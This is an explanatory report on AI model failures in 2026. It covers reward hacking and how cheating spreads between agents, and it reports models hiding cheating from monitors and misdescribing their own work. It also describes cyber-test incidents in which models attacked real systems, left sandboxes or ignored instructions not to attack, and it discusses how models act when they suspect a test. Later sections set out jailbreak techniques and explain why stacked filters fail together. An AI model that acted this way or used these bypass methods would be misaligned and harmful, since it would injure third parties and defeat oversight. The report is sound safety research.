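Models also cause harm when nobody attacks them, poisons their training data or asks for anything forbidden. The most familiar example is a false answer, which usually does damage only if someone relies on it, but agents can do damage directly. Some cheat on their tasks, and in 2026 several broke into the computer systems of companies that had nothing to do with their work.

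### False answers

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem first to pre-training. A model will make errors wherever it has no way to tell true statements from false ones. For example, if its training data barely mentioned someone's birthday, it can still produce a date that looks as plausible as the correct one.

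Later training could teach the model to admit that it does not know, but the usual way of scoring answers discourages this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so the model never loses by guessing. If a wrong answer instead costs c points, a guess earns on average

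p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise models to do well on tests that penalise uncertainty. They want the best-known tests to change their scoring, because adding new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

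A penalty helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right, and users benefit only if the answer reflects that estimate. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models expressed doubt in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Of the answers that expressed no doubt, 40.2% were wrong, so a confident tone was weak evidence that an answer was right. In 471 attempts to answer questions that left out a necessary detail, the models noted the gap or stated an assumption only 27 times.

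### How training teaches models to cheat

An agent that cheats also produces a result that looks better than it is. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. NIST, the American standards agency, says developers who train models by reinforcement learning have to design the tasks carefully, or the models may settle on such unintended solutions. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models for shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, working out the answer from information stored near the task, and tampering with the function that scores their work.

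Reinforcement learning can make a small tendency to cheat grow. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β), so two answers with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the starting model. Suppose that on a hard programming task the starting model succeeds honestly 1% of the time, succeeds by cheating 4% of the time and otherwise fails, and that the scoring program gives both kinds of success the same reward. Training that eliminates nearly all the failures leaves the ratio at one to four, so the model cheats about 80% of the time. If the task has no honest solution, cheating is the only success that training can reinforce.

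When developers penalise the cheating they detect, they may teach a model to hide it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which the reward depended partly on whether a monitor detected cheating in the models' written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the models continued to cheat and wrote reasoning that concealed their intention to do so.

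In a related habit, a model recognises a rule and then argues that it need not follow it. Anthropic searched its own training records for this habit with a classifier, which flagged about 2% to 4% of training episodes for five recent models. In the flagged episodes for one of them, Claude Mythos 5, the most common argument was that the tests would not check for the violation. The rates did not rise during training, which suggests that the tasks did not directly reward the habit.

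### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan measures cheating by running agents in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. It keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Rates differed widely among models it tested in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

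Even at the lowest of these rates, a business whose agents carry out 100 independent tasks has about a 55% chance of at least one case of cheating.

Measured cheating rates are higher in tests that make the shortcut more tempting. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports early results from a benchmark of tasks designed to tempt agents into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, about 30%. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also claimed to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code. These false descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first thought the automatic grader had made errors. Measured rates can therefore be too low if the grader relies on an agent's own account of its work.

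### Cheating that spreads between agents

Developers usually test agents one at a time, but companies increasingly have them work in teams. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to see what happens when agents can read one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

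When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

Seeing a teammate's accepted cheat had a much larger effect on some models. The table shows the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the team's record.

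| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Other Anthropic models may not behave this way. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern with earlier models, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

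Rejecting cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid considers whether an accepted cheat acts as permission or simply shows the agent a method that works. Permission plays a part, because adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Copying remained common, which suggests that seeing a working method matters too.

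Warnings from honest agents helped more, but only if they came early. After a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat as accepted, but 82% still cheated when the record already labelled it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

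Cheating did not always carry over to a second problem. After exposure to an accepted cheat, 70% of agents also cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. The models' weights never changed, so the cheating depended on what was in the agents' context.

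The results show that a model's behaviour when it works alone can be a poor predictor of its behaviour in a team. The rates are not estimates of how often cheating would spread in a real company, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task had the same kind of fault.

### When a habit of cheating leads to attacks

Cheating that a model learns in training is part of its weights and can affect other kinds of tasks. Anthropic studied this after an incident at OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The attack reached the sharing site Hugging Face.

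Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the incident, in which an agent had a task it could not complete honestly. None of the eight released models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Researchers had deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, and this version attacked in 38% of runs.

The ordinary version of Opus 4.8 was among the eight models that never attacked, so the extra training is the most likely cause. A narrow fault in training led to much worse behaviour elsewhere, as in the emergent misalignment that follows training on insecure code. But the researchers were trying to produce a model that cheats, so the result shows what heavy exposure to flawed tasks can do. Ordinary training may contain far fewer such tasks.

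### Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Some models that had received no such training also attacked real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents that occurred while it was testing its models' hacking skills. In each test, a model had to find secret information on a fictional network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

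| Model | What happened | How Anthropic explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model then entered a security company's database. | It disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name, downloaded users' data and deleted records. | It recognised the company as real but did not check whether it had permission. |
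| An internal research model | It entered outside accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. | It had checked whether the internet was real and misread the results. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It tried to abandon an impossible task, could not, and entered an outside system. | It treated the system as part of the exercise. |

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, although few of those transcripts would have given a model the same opportunity.

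In its first account, in July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were part of a simulation. After learning more, it withdrew this account in its September assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to complete a task even when this could cause harm.

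To test the explanation, researchers restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence. Opus 4.7 continued to act against the real company in about 69% of these reruns. Adding a record showing that the business was long established made almost no difference. Adding a notice that forbade access reduced the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Information about permission changed this model's behaviour, but the model almost never raised the question of permission on its own.

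Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Clearer signs that the internet was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Pursuing the task had apparently distorted how the model interpreted the evidence.

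Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or had any goal beyond the exercise. It considers such attacks unlikely in ordinary use, where users do not ask for a cyberattack and filters are active. However, its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

### Knowing better and acting anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a separate incident in its own tests in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

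In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this attack in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

As the evidence grew, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. Of the seven models tested, only Opus 5.5 did not.

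Much of the reasoning the models used to justify the attacks was plainly invalid. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. In other cases, the models did not consider the harm. They reasoned explicitly about it in only 11% to 57% of the runs that included an attack, depending on the model.

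Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not check this because they lacked details of the training process. Yong and Bach observed a similar mismatch in models that labelled a request unsafe and then answered it. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right, a test that asks a model what it should do will make an agent look safer than it is.

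A model's biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the September case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%.

### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic turned the incidents into standard tests and ran them on several models. In one test, the model can finish a hacking exercise only by going outside its permitted scope. In another, an agent can complete an ordinary programming task only by trying to leave its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. The first results column gives the share of runs in which the model took a severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system.

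| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

An automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures, but each still took a severely harmful action in almost a third of the hacking exercises.

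Training probably accounts for some of the improvement. Anthropic found that adding more safety-related tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning in situations outside the training. It also suspects that a habit of cheating caused most of the attempts to leave the sandbox, and that removing exploitable training tasks has helped. It could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning, or explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than the models before and after it.

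The next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, did better again. Anthropic released it in November 2026 together with Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 still used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5.

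Newer models are not always better behaved. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had been willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) adds that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones.

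OpenAI found the problem through testing before release, whereas Anthropic's tests had not revealed how severe it was in Mythos 5. But OpenAI's training had still produced a model that the company considered too unsafe to sell. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, has the low cheating rate that Gray Swan measured. That rate does not show whether OpenAI also corrected the deception, since an agent can mislead its user without cheating on a task.

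### Models that suspect a test

Developers can also train against such behaviour directly. OpenAI has used deliberative alignment to discourage covert actions, in which an agent does something it should not and hides it. A model that takes fewer covert actions in tests after this training may have become more honest, better at recognising tests and behaving well in them, or both.

A simple calculation shows how far the two can diverge. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test. If it misbehaves at rate a when it suspects one and at rate b when it does not, the measured rate is

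s · a + (1 − s) · b

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of test cases, and misbehaves in 1% of those cases and 20% of the rest. The test would measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.9%, but if the model never suspected a test in ordinary use, it would misbehave 20% of the time there. Training that only made the model suspect tests more often would lower the measured rate without changing how the model behaves outside the test.

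Evidence from late 2026 suggests that this is a practical problem. In a task that tempted agents to cheat, peralice added one line to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a few days and tested one such line, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary programming benchmark, which nobody had built as a trap. Its improvement over Fable 5.1 may therefore be partly limited to situations that look like traps.

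Anthropic has measured how often such suspicion influences its models. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the results from the company's own safety documents. The share of test transcripts showing this influence was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

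AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. This is much higher than Anthropic's figure but compatible with it, because AISI's measure is looser and a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

Suspicion of being tested may also explain part of the progress between models. In the reconstruction by Järviniemi and colleagues, Opus 5.5 was the only model without the gap between words and actions. After reading its transcripts, they concluded that its better behaviour might come partly from greater awareness that someone could be testing its alignment.

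A model can behave worse if it suspects that its situation is not real. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, every run with a severely harmful action included some statement that the situation was not real. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but took the people to be bots or actors. A model may take more risks if it concludes that nothing real is at stake, and may be more careful if it concludes that someone is judging its conduct. A test can therefore make a model look more or less safe than it is in use.

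The models were right that they were in simulations, so some of their harmful actions may mean little. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating these actions as important evidence. In the original incident, Mythos 5 had claimed that real people were part of a simulation, and some models say during ordinary use that they are in one.

Anthropic's written principles for Claude encourage it to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If a model did so, its suspicion would not distort the results. cheema points out that Anthropic's safety document for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test would carry over to ordinary use.

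## How well current models resist misuse and how much of that comes from training

Someone who tries to misuse a commercial chatbot has to get past the model's refusals as well as the developer's filters and account checks. Outside testers usually can't switch off the filters and checks, so most independent tests in 2026 attacked the service as a whole. These tests measure how hard the service is to misuse, but working out how much of that resistance comes from training takes further evidence.

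### The price of a reliable jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. The team collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

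The team had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. They tried every attack on eight requests per domain and ran only the promising attacks on the rest. A jailbreak counted as universal if it obtained harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
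|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

About one in 16 random attacks was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, compared with three-quarters of the expert's attacks. Random and expert attacks worked well in the same domains, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weak points more efficiently.

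The prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, therefore presents them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not of what anyone would pay for one. The summary also states that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain. That claim goes beyond the full results, which count a jailbreak even if it works in only one domain and include none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

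No universal jailbreak was found among 1,000 random attacks, but up to about 0.3% of the attacks the toolkit can produce could still be universal jailbreaks. The toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could work on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because these cost too much to run on this scale. Such attacks defeated most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues retested.

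The difference between developers is nonetheless large, and it spans more than one generation of models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, also had no universal jailbreaks. The ten that the expert had found in biology for Grok 4.3 were gone in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more in each of the other four domains. A separate ranking by the security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

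### A model that refused every direct request

Two months earlier, FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that the model refused all direct requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three attacks that needed no machine learning expertise, and these succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain.

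The easiest attack took about 15 minutes to prepare and reused, unchanged, a prompt posted on social media for defeating an earlier DeepSeek model. Of the other two, one falsely claimed special authority and took about 45 minutes to prepare, and one supplied the start of the model's answer and took about 150 minutes. DeepSeek could block the public prompt on its own servers, but it cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

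The same model did much better on standard tests. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, scored DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, using two well-known automatic attacks from a public benchmark. A developer who relied on that score, or on the model's perfect record with direct requests, would have had no warning that a prompt already in circulation could jailbreak the model.

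### From one attempt to fifty

Unlike FAR.AI, Gray Swan tracks the chance that a single jailbreak attempt, of one or several messages, gets a model to help with a chemical or biological weapon. A model can have no universal jailbreak and still help in some of these attempts. The table also gives the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
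|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

GPT-6.2 Astra resists about 99 in 100 chemical attacks, but under the formula, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once. The relative gap between models also shrinks with repeated attempts. Gemini 4 Neon is four times as likely as Astra to fail on a single attempt, but less than twice as likely to fail at least once in 50.

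#### Why the formula can be wrong in both directions

The formula overstates the share of attackers who succeed if the chance of success varies with who is attacking or what they ask. Suppose that one attacker in ten has a 14% chance per attempt and the other nine have no chance. The average is still 1.4%, but after 50 attempts only about 10% of attackers have succeeded, rather than the 51% the formula gives.

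Gray Swan's contest totals suggest that skill varies a great deal. Of 4,508 participants, 1,179 succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. Participants sent about 1,260 messages on average, and 2.8% of all messages succeeded. If everyone had sent 1,260 messages with that same chance of success, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once. However, some participants probably gave up after a few messages, which would also produce failures. Someone of average skill who stopped after ten would have a 75% chance of never succeeding.

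The formula understates the danger if attackers learn from earlier attempts. If the chance of success is 1.4% for each of the first ten attempts, then rises to 5% because the attacker has noticed what the model refuses, the chance of at least one success within 50 attempts is 89%. Sharing prompts has an even stronger effect, as the reused DeepSeek prompt shows.

#### What account bans change

A company that runs its own model can close the account of someone who keeps trying. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds and b the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. Every attempt then ends in success, a ban or another try, so the chance of succeeding before a ban is

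p / (p + (1 − p) · b)

If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of succeeding and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of getting the attacker banned, an attacker who keeps trying until banned succeeds about 12% of the time. If the chance of success per attempt is 5.7%, the figure is 38%. Bans therefore preserve much of the protection that a low success rate per attempt provides, which attackers could otherwise overcome by trying indefinitely.

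They do so only if new accounts are hard to get. With five accounts, the attacker's chance of success against the stronger model rises from 12% to 49%. The calculation also changes if the company bans the attacker only after they have the answer, since the ban then prevents only later attempts. For a downloaded model, b is zero.

### Covert tests by US government investigators

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for the US Congress, used real accounts to covertly test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2026, describes the tests, which took place the previous spring. Two platforms provided information for building and setting off a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and two provided information for attacking the electrical grid. Obtaining the information took less than 12 hours in each case.

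*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds details from the full report. The investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI, and GAO assigned the scenarios to platforms at random. They began with prewritten prompts from NIST, academic studies and the research organisation MITRE, none of which worked on any of the four platforms, so a test that stopped there would have found no failures. They then improvised, choosing each message in response to the last answer, and succeeded on all four.

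GAO reports that the safeguards led to refusals, deleted content and suspended accounts, but that its investigators got past them with common techniques. According to Brinsa, one company suspended the covert account only after the test had ended.

GAO obtained plans from Claude and ChatGPT, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's or OpenAI's models a few months later. These findings are compatible because the tests differed. GAO needed only one useful conversation, while FAR.AI looked for a single method that worked on most requests in a domain. GAO's investigators also adapted to each answer, unlike FAR.AI's jailbreak attempts. Attacks on the grid with drones or firearms fall outside FAR.AI's five domains. The companies had also changed their products since the spring, so improvement may explain part of the difference.

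Researchers at the technology company Cisco also succeeded by adapting their prompts over several turns. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that they obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%.

GAO did not publish which platform produced which plan, and one test per platform was too few to rank them. The results show that people without special skills could get past the safeguards of four leading services in a day or two of work, but not how often such people would succeed.

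### Filters around the model

Developers add filters because they can update them without retraining the model, and because a filter only has to estimate whether a text is dangerous, without having to balance that risk against helping the user as a chatbot does.

An input classifier is a model, usually a small one, that scores how likely a request is to be harmful, based on the user's message and often the earlier conversation. The service blocks the request if the score exceeds a threshold. An output classifier does the same with the answer and can stop it before the user has read it. Some developers also monitor the model's written reasoning or use probes that measure its internal activity while it runs.

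A classifier's threshold involves the same trade-off as refusal training. If a service receives 100 million harmless requests a day and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, it will block a million. Blocking can also hinder people who protect the public. According to The Next Web, Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

Timm and colleagues recommend combining all these filters with training. An output filter can catch a dangerous answer even when the request was disguised. If the attacker has asked for the answer in code, monitoring the model's reasoning may still reveal the content in plain language, because the model does not have to reason in the style the user demands.

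### How much training contributes

A refusal looks much the same to a user whether it came from the model or from a filter. The Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, is one attempt to tell the two apart. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the index as a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with refusals counting more. The index combines four public tests with the company's own test of common jailbreaks. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or the sexual abuse of children.

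The company tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without filters. An open-weight model's score therefore reflects training alone, while a closed model's also reflects any filters. If closed models score higher, the index can't show that their developers train them better.

Artificial Analysis also separates refusals by the model from refusals by the API, the interface through which programs use the service. This split does not measure how many attacks each layer would stop alone. Suppose that a filter and a model would each stop 900 of 1,000 attacks, and that their failures are independent. If the filter acts first, it stops 900, the model refuses 90 of the remaining 100, and ten get through. The filter would account for ten times as many refusals as the model, although the two are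 equally strong.

A better test would run the same attacks on the same model with the filters on and off. Usually only the developer can do this, as Anthropic did in its browser test of prompt injection. Even without filters, Claude Opus 5 withstood far more attacks than Opus 4.8, so the model itself must have changed, most likely through better training. Filters stopped the remaining attacks. But resisting prompt injection is a different problem from refusing a user who wants help with a weapon.

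For that kind of user, the evidence is less direct. Training gets models to refuse nearly all plain harmful requests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every one it was given, and Timm and colleagues found that without a jailbreak, all the models they tested refused almost all of the most technical requests. This is valuable because many people who ask for something harmful will not look up a jailbreak.

The services that best resist people trying to bypass their safeguards are those with the most developed filters. Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. They attribute the strength of both companies' current safeguards to more than a year of work on such layers. This is a plausible inference, but it has not been measured, and the same companies may also train their models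 better. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol offer some support. It had no universal jailbreak for weapons or hacking, where OpenAI has concentrated its safeguards, but it did much worse than Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's prompt injection benchmark.

The developers do not rely on training alone either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists training alongside isolated test environments, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring. OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time in *Path to Astra* (2026), meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company concluded that such a model needs stronger safeguards.

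Training probably accounts for most refusals of undisguised harmful requests and a smaller share of the resistance to determined attackers. It matters most where there are no filters, as with downloaded models, and for the many kinds of crime that weapons and hacking filters do not cover. No published test measures how much of the resistance comes from training in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When layers multiply protection and when they fail together

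The case for defence in depth rests on multiplication. If a model complies with 5% of attacks and a filter misses 5%, only 0.25% get past both, provided that the failures are independent. In general, the share that gets through is

P(model complies) × P(filter misses, given that the model complies)

The second factor matters more, because a filter could perform very well on average and still add little if it mostly catches requests the model would have refused anyway.

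Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found this pattern in open models. Karne prepared blunt, direct and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the aim of each request the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B was given each version eight times. It answered 12 of the blunt versions at least once, compared with 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. AI graders compared each answer with the original request and judged most of the answers harmful.

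The filters had the same weakness. Karne set each one to flag 1% of harmless messages. Qwen3Guard, a filter from Alibaba, flagged 99% of the blunt versions and 40% of the indirect ones. Across all three versions, the model answered 22% of the requests and the filter missed 24%. If those failures were independent, about 5% would have got past both, but by Karne's figures about 14% did. Softer wording was enough to get past both, without a specially designed attack.

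Measurements inside the chatbot and the filter suggest that this happened because both had learned to treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. The signal linked to harm was weaker in both when a request was less explicit.

Adding more filters of the same kind did not solve the problem. Each additional filter also flags some harmless messages, so a developer who wants to keep false alarms at 1% overall has to make each filter flag fewer messages. Under that limit, no pair of filters did better than the best single filter when either one could block a request. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly, all seven filters together let 184 through, compared with 153 for the best one alone.

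Better training data helped more. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of each request, together with harmless requests at different levels of explicitness, the share of answered requests it caught rose from 24% to 89%. Karne tested only filters that read the request or the model's internal activity while processing it, so commercial filters may do better, especially those that read the finished answer.

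Layers of safeguards are more likely to fail independently, and so multiply protection, when they use different evidence. An output filter can detect dangerous instructions in an answer even if the question seemed harmless, and a check on an account's history can detect a pattern that no single message contains. Layers are more likely to fail together if developers trained them on similar data, or if the same disguise hides the content from all of them.

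An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt has another advantage. Suppose one random disguise in 100 gets past the filter and one in 100 gets past the model. An attacker who has to get past both at once needs about 10,000 attempts on average, while one who can work on the filter first and then the model needs about 200, as long as the two disguises work together. Developers can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocked the request, though a difference in wording or speed may still reveal which one it was.

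### What counts as a successful attack

#### Errors by automatic graders

Testers use AI models to grade answers because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of them by hand. In FAR.AI's test, each answer received three scores from 0 to 1, for how fully it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many dangerous details it contained from a list prepared in advance. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least 0.75 on the first two and at least 0.5 on the third.

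Timm and colleagues compared the automatic graders' judgements with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless answers as harmful and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. In biology, they missed 33% of harmful answers.

Those misses can keep a jailbreak below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. If the graders missed a third of harmful answers from every attack, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67%. The errors can't be that uniform, since the test found universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3, but the true numbers are probably higher than those reported. The miss rate is least certain for the strongest models, which produced few harmful answers for the human reviewers to check.

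A grader's false alarms distort results more when attacks rarely succeed. If 1% of attacks on a model succeeded, a grader with FAR.AI's overall error rates would report a success rate of 3.0%, and three-quarters of the successes it counted would be mistakes. A difference between models at 1.4% and 2.3% means little unless the grader's false alarm rate is well below both.

#### Disguised intent

Grading also requires deciding which requests are harmful. FAR.AI asked experts to help select technical requests that have little legitimate use and that an attacker could not make harmless by rephrasing. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where the same procedures are common in industry and teaching. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark built for these cases, in which one answer could support either research or harm. A real attacker would choose such requests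 where possible, so tests that leave them out cover the cases that are easiest to defend.

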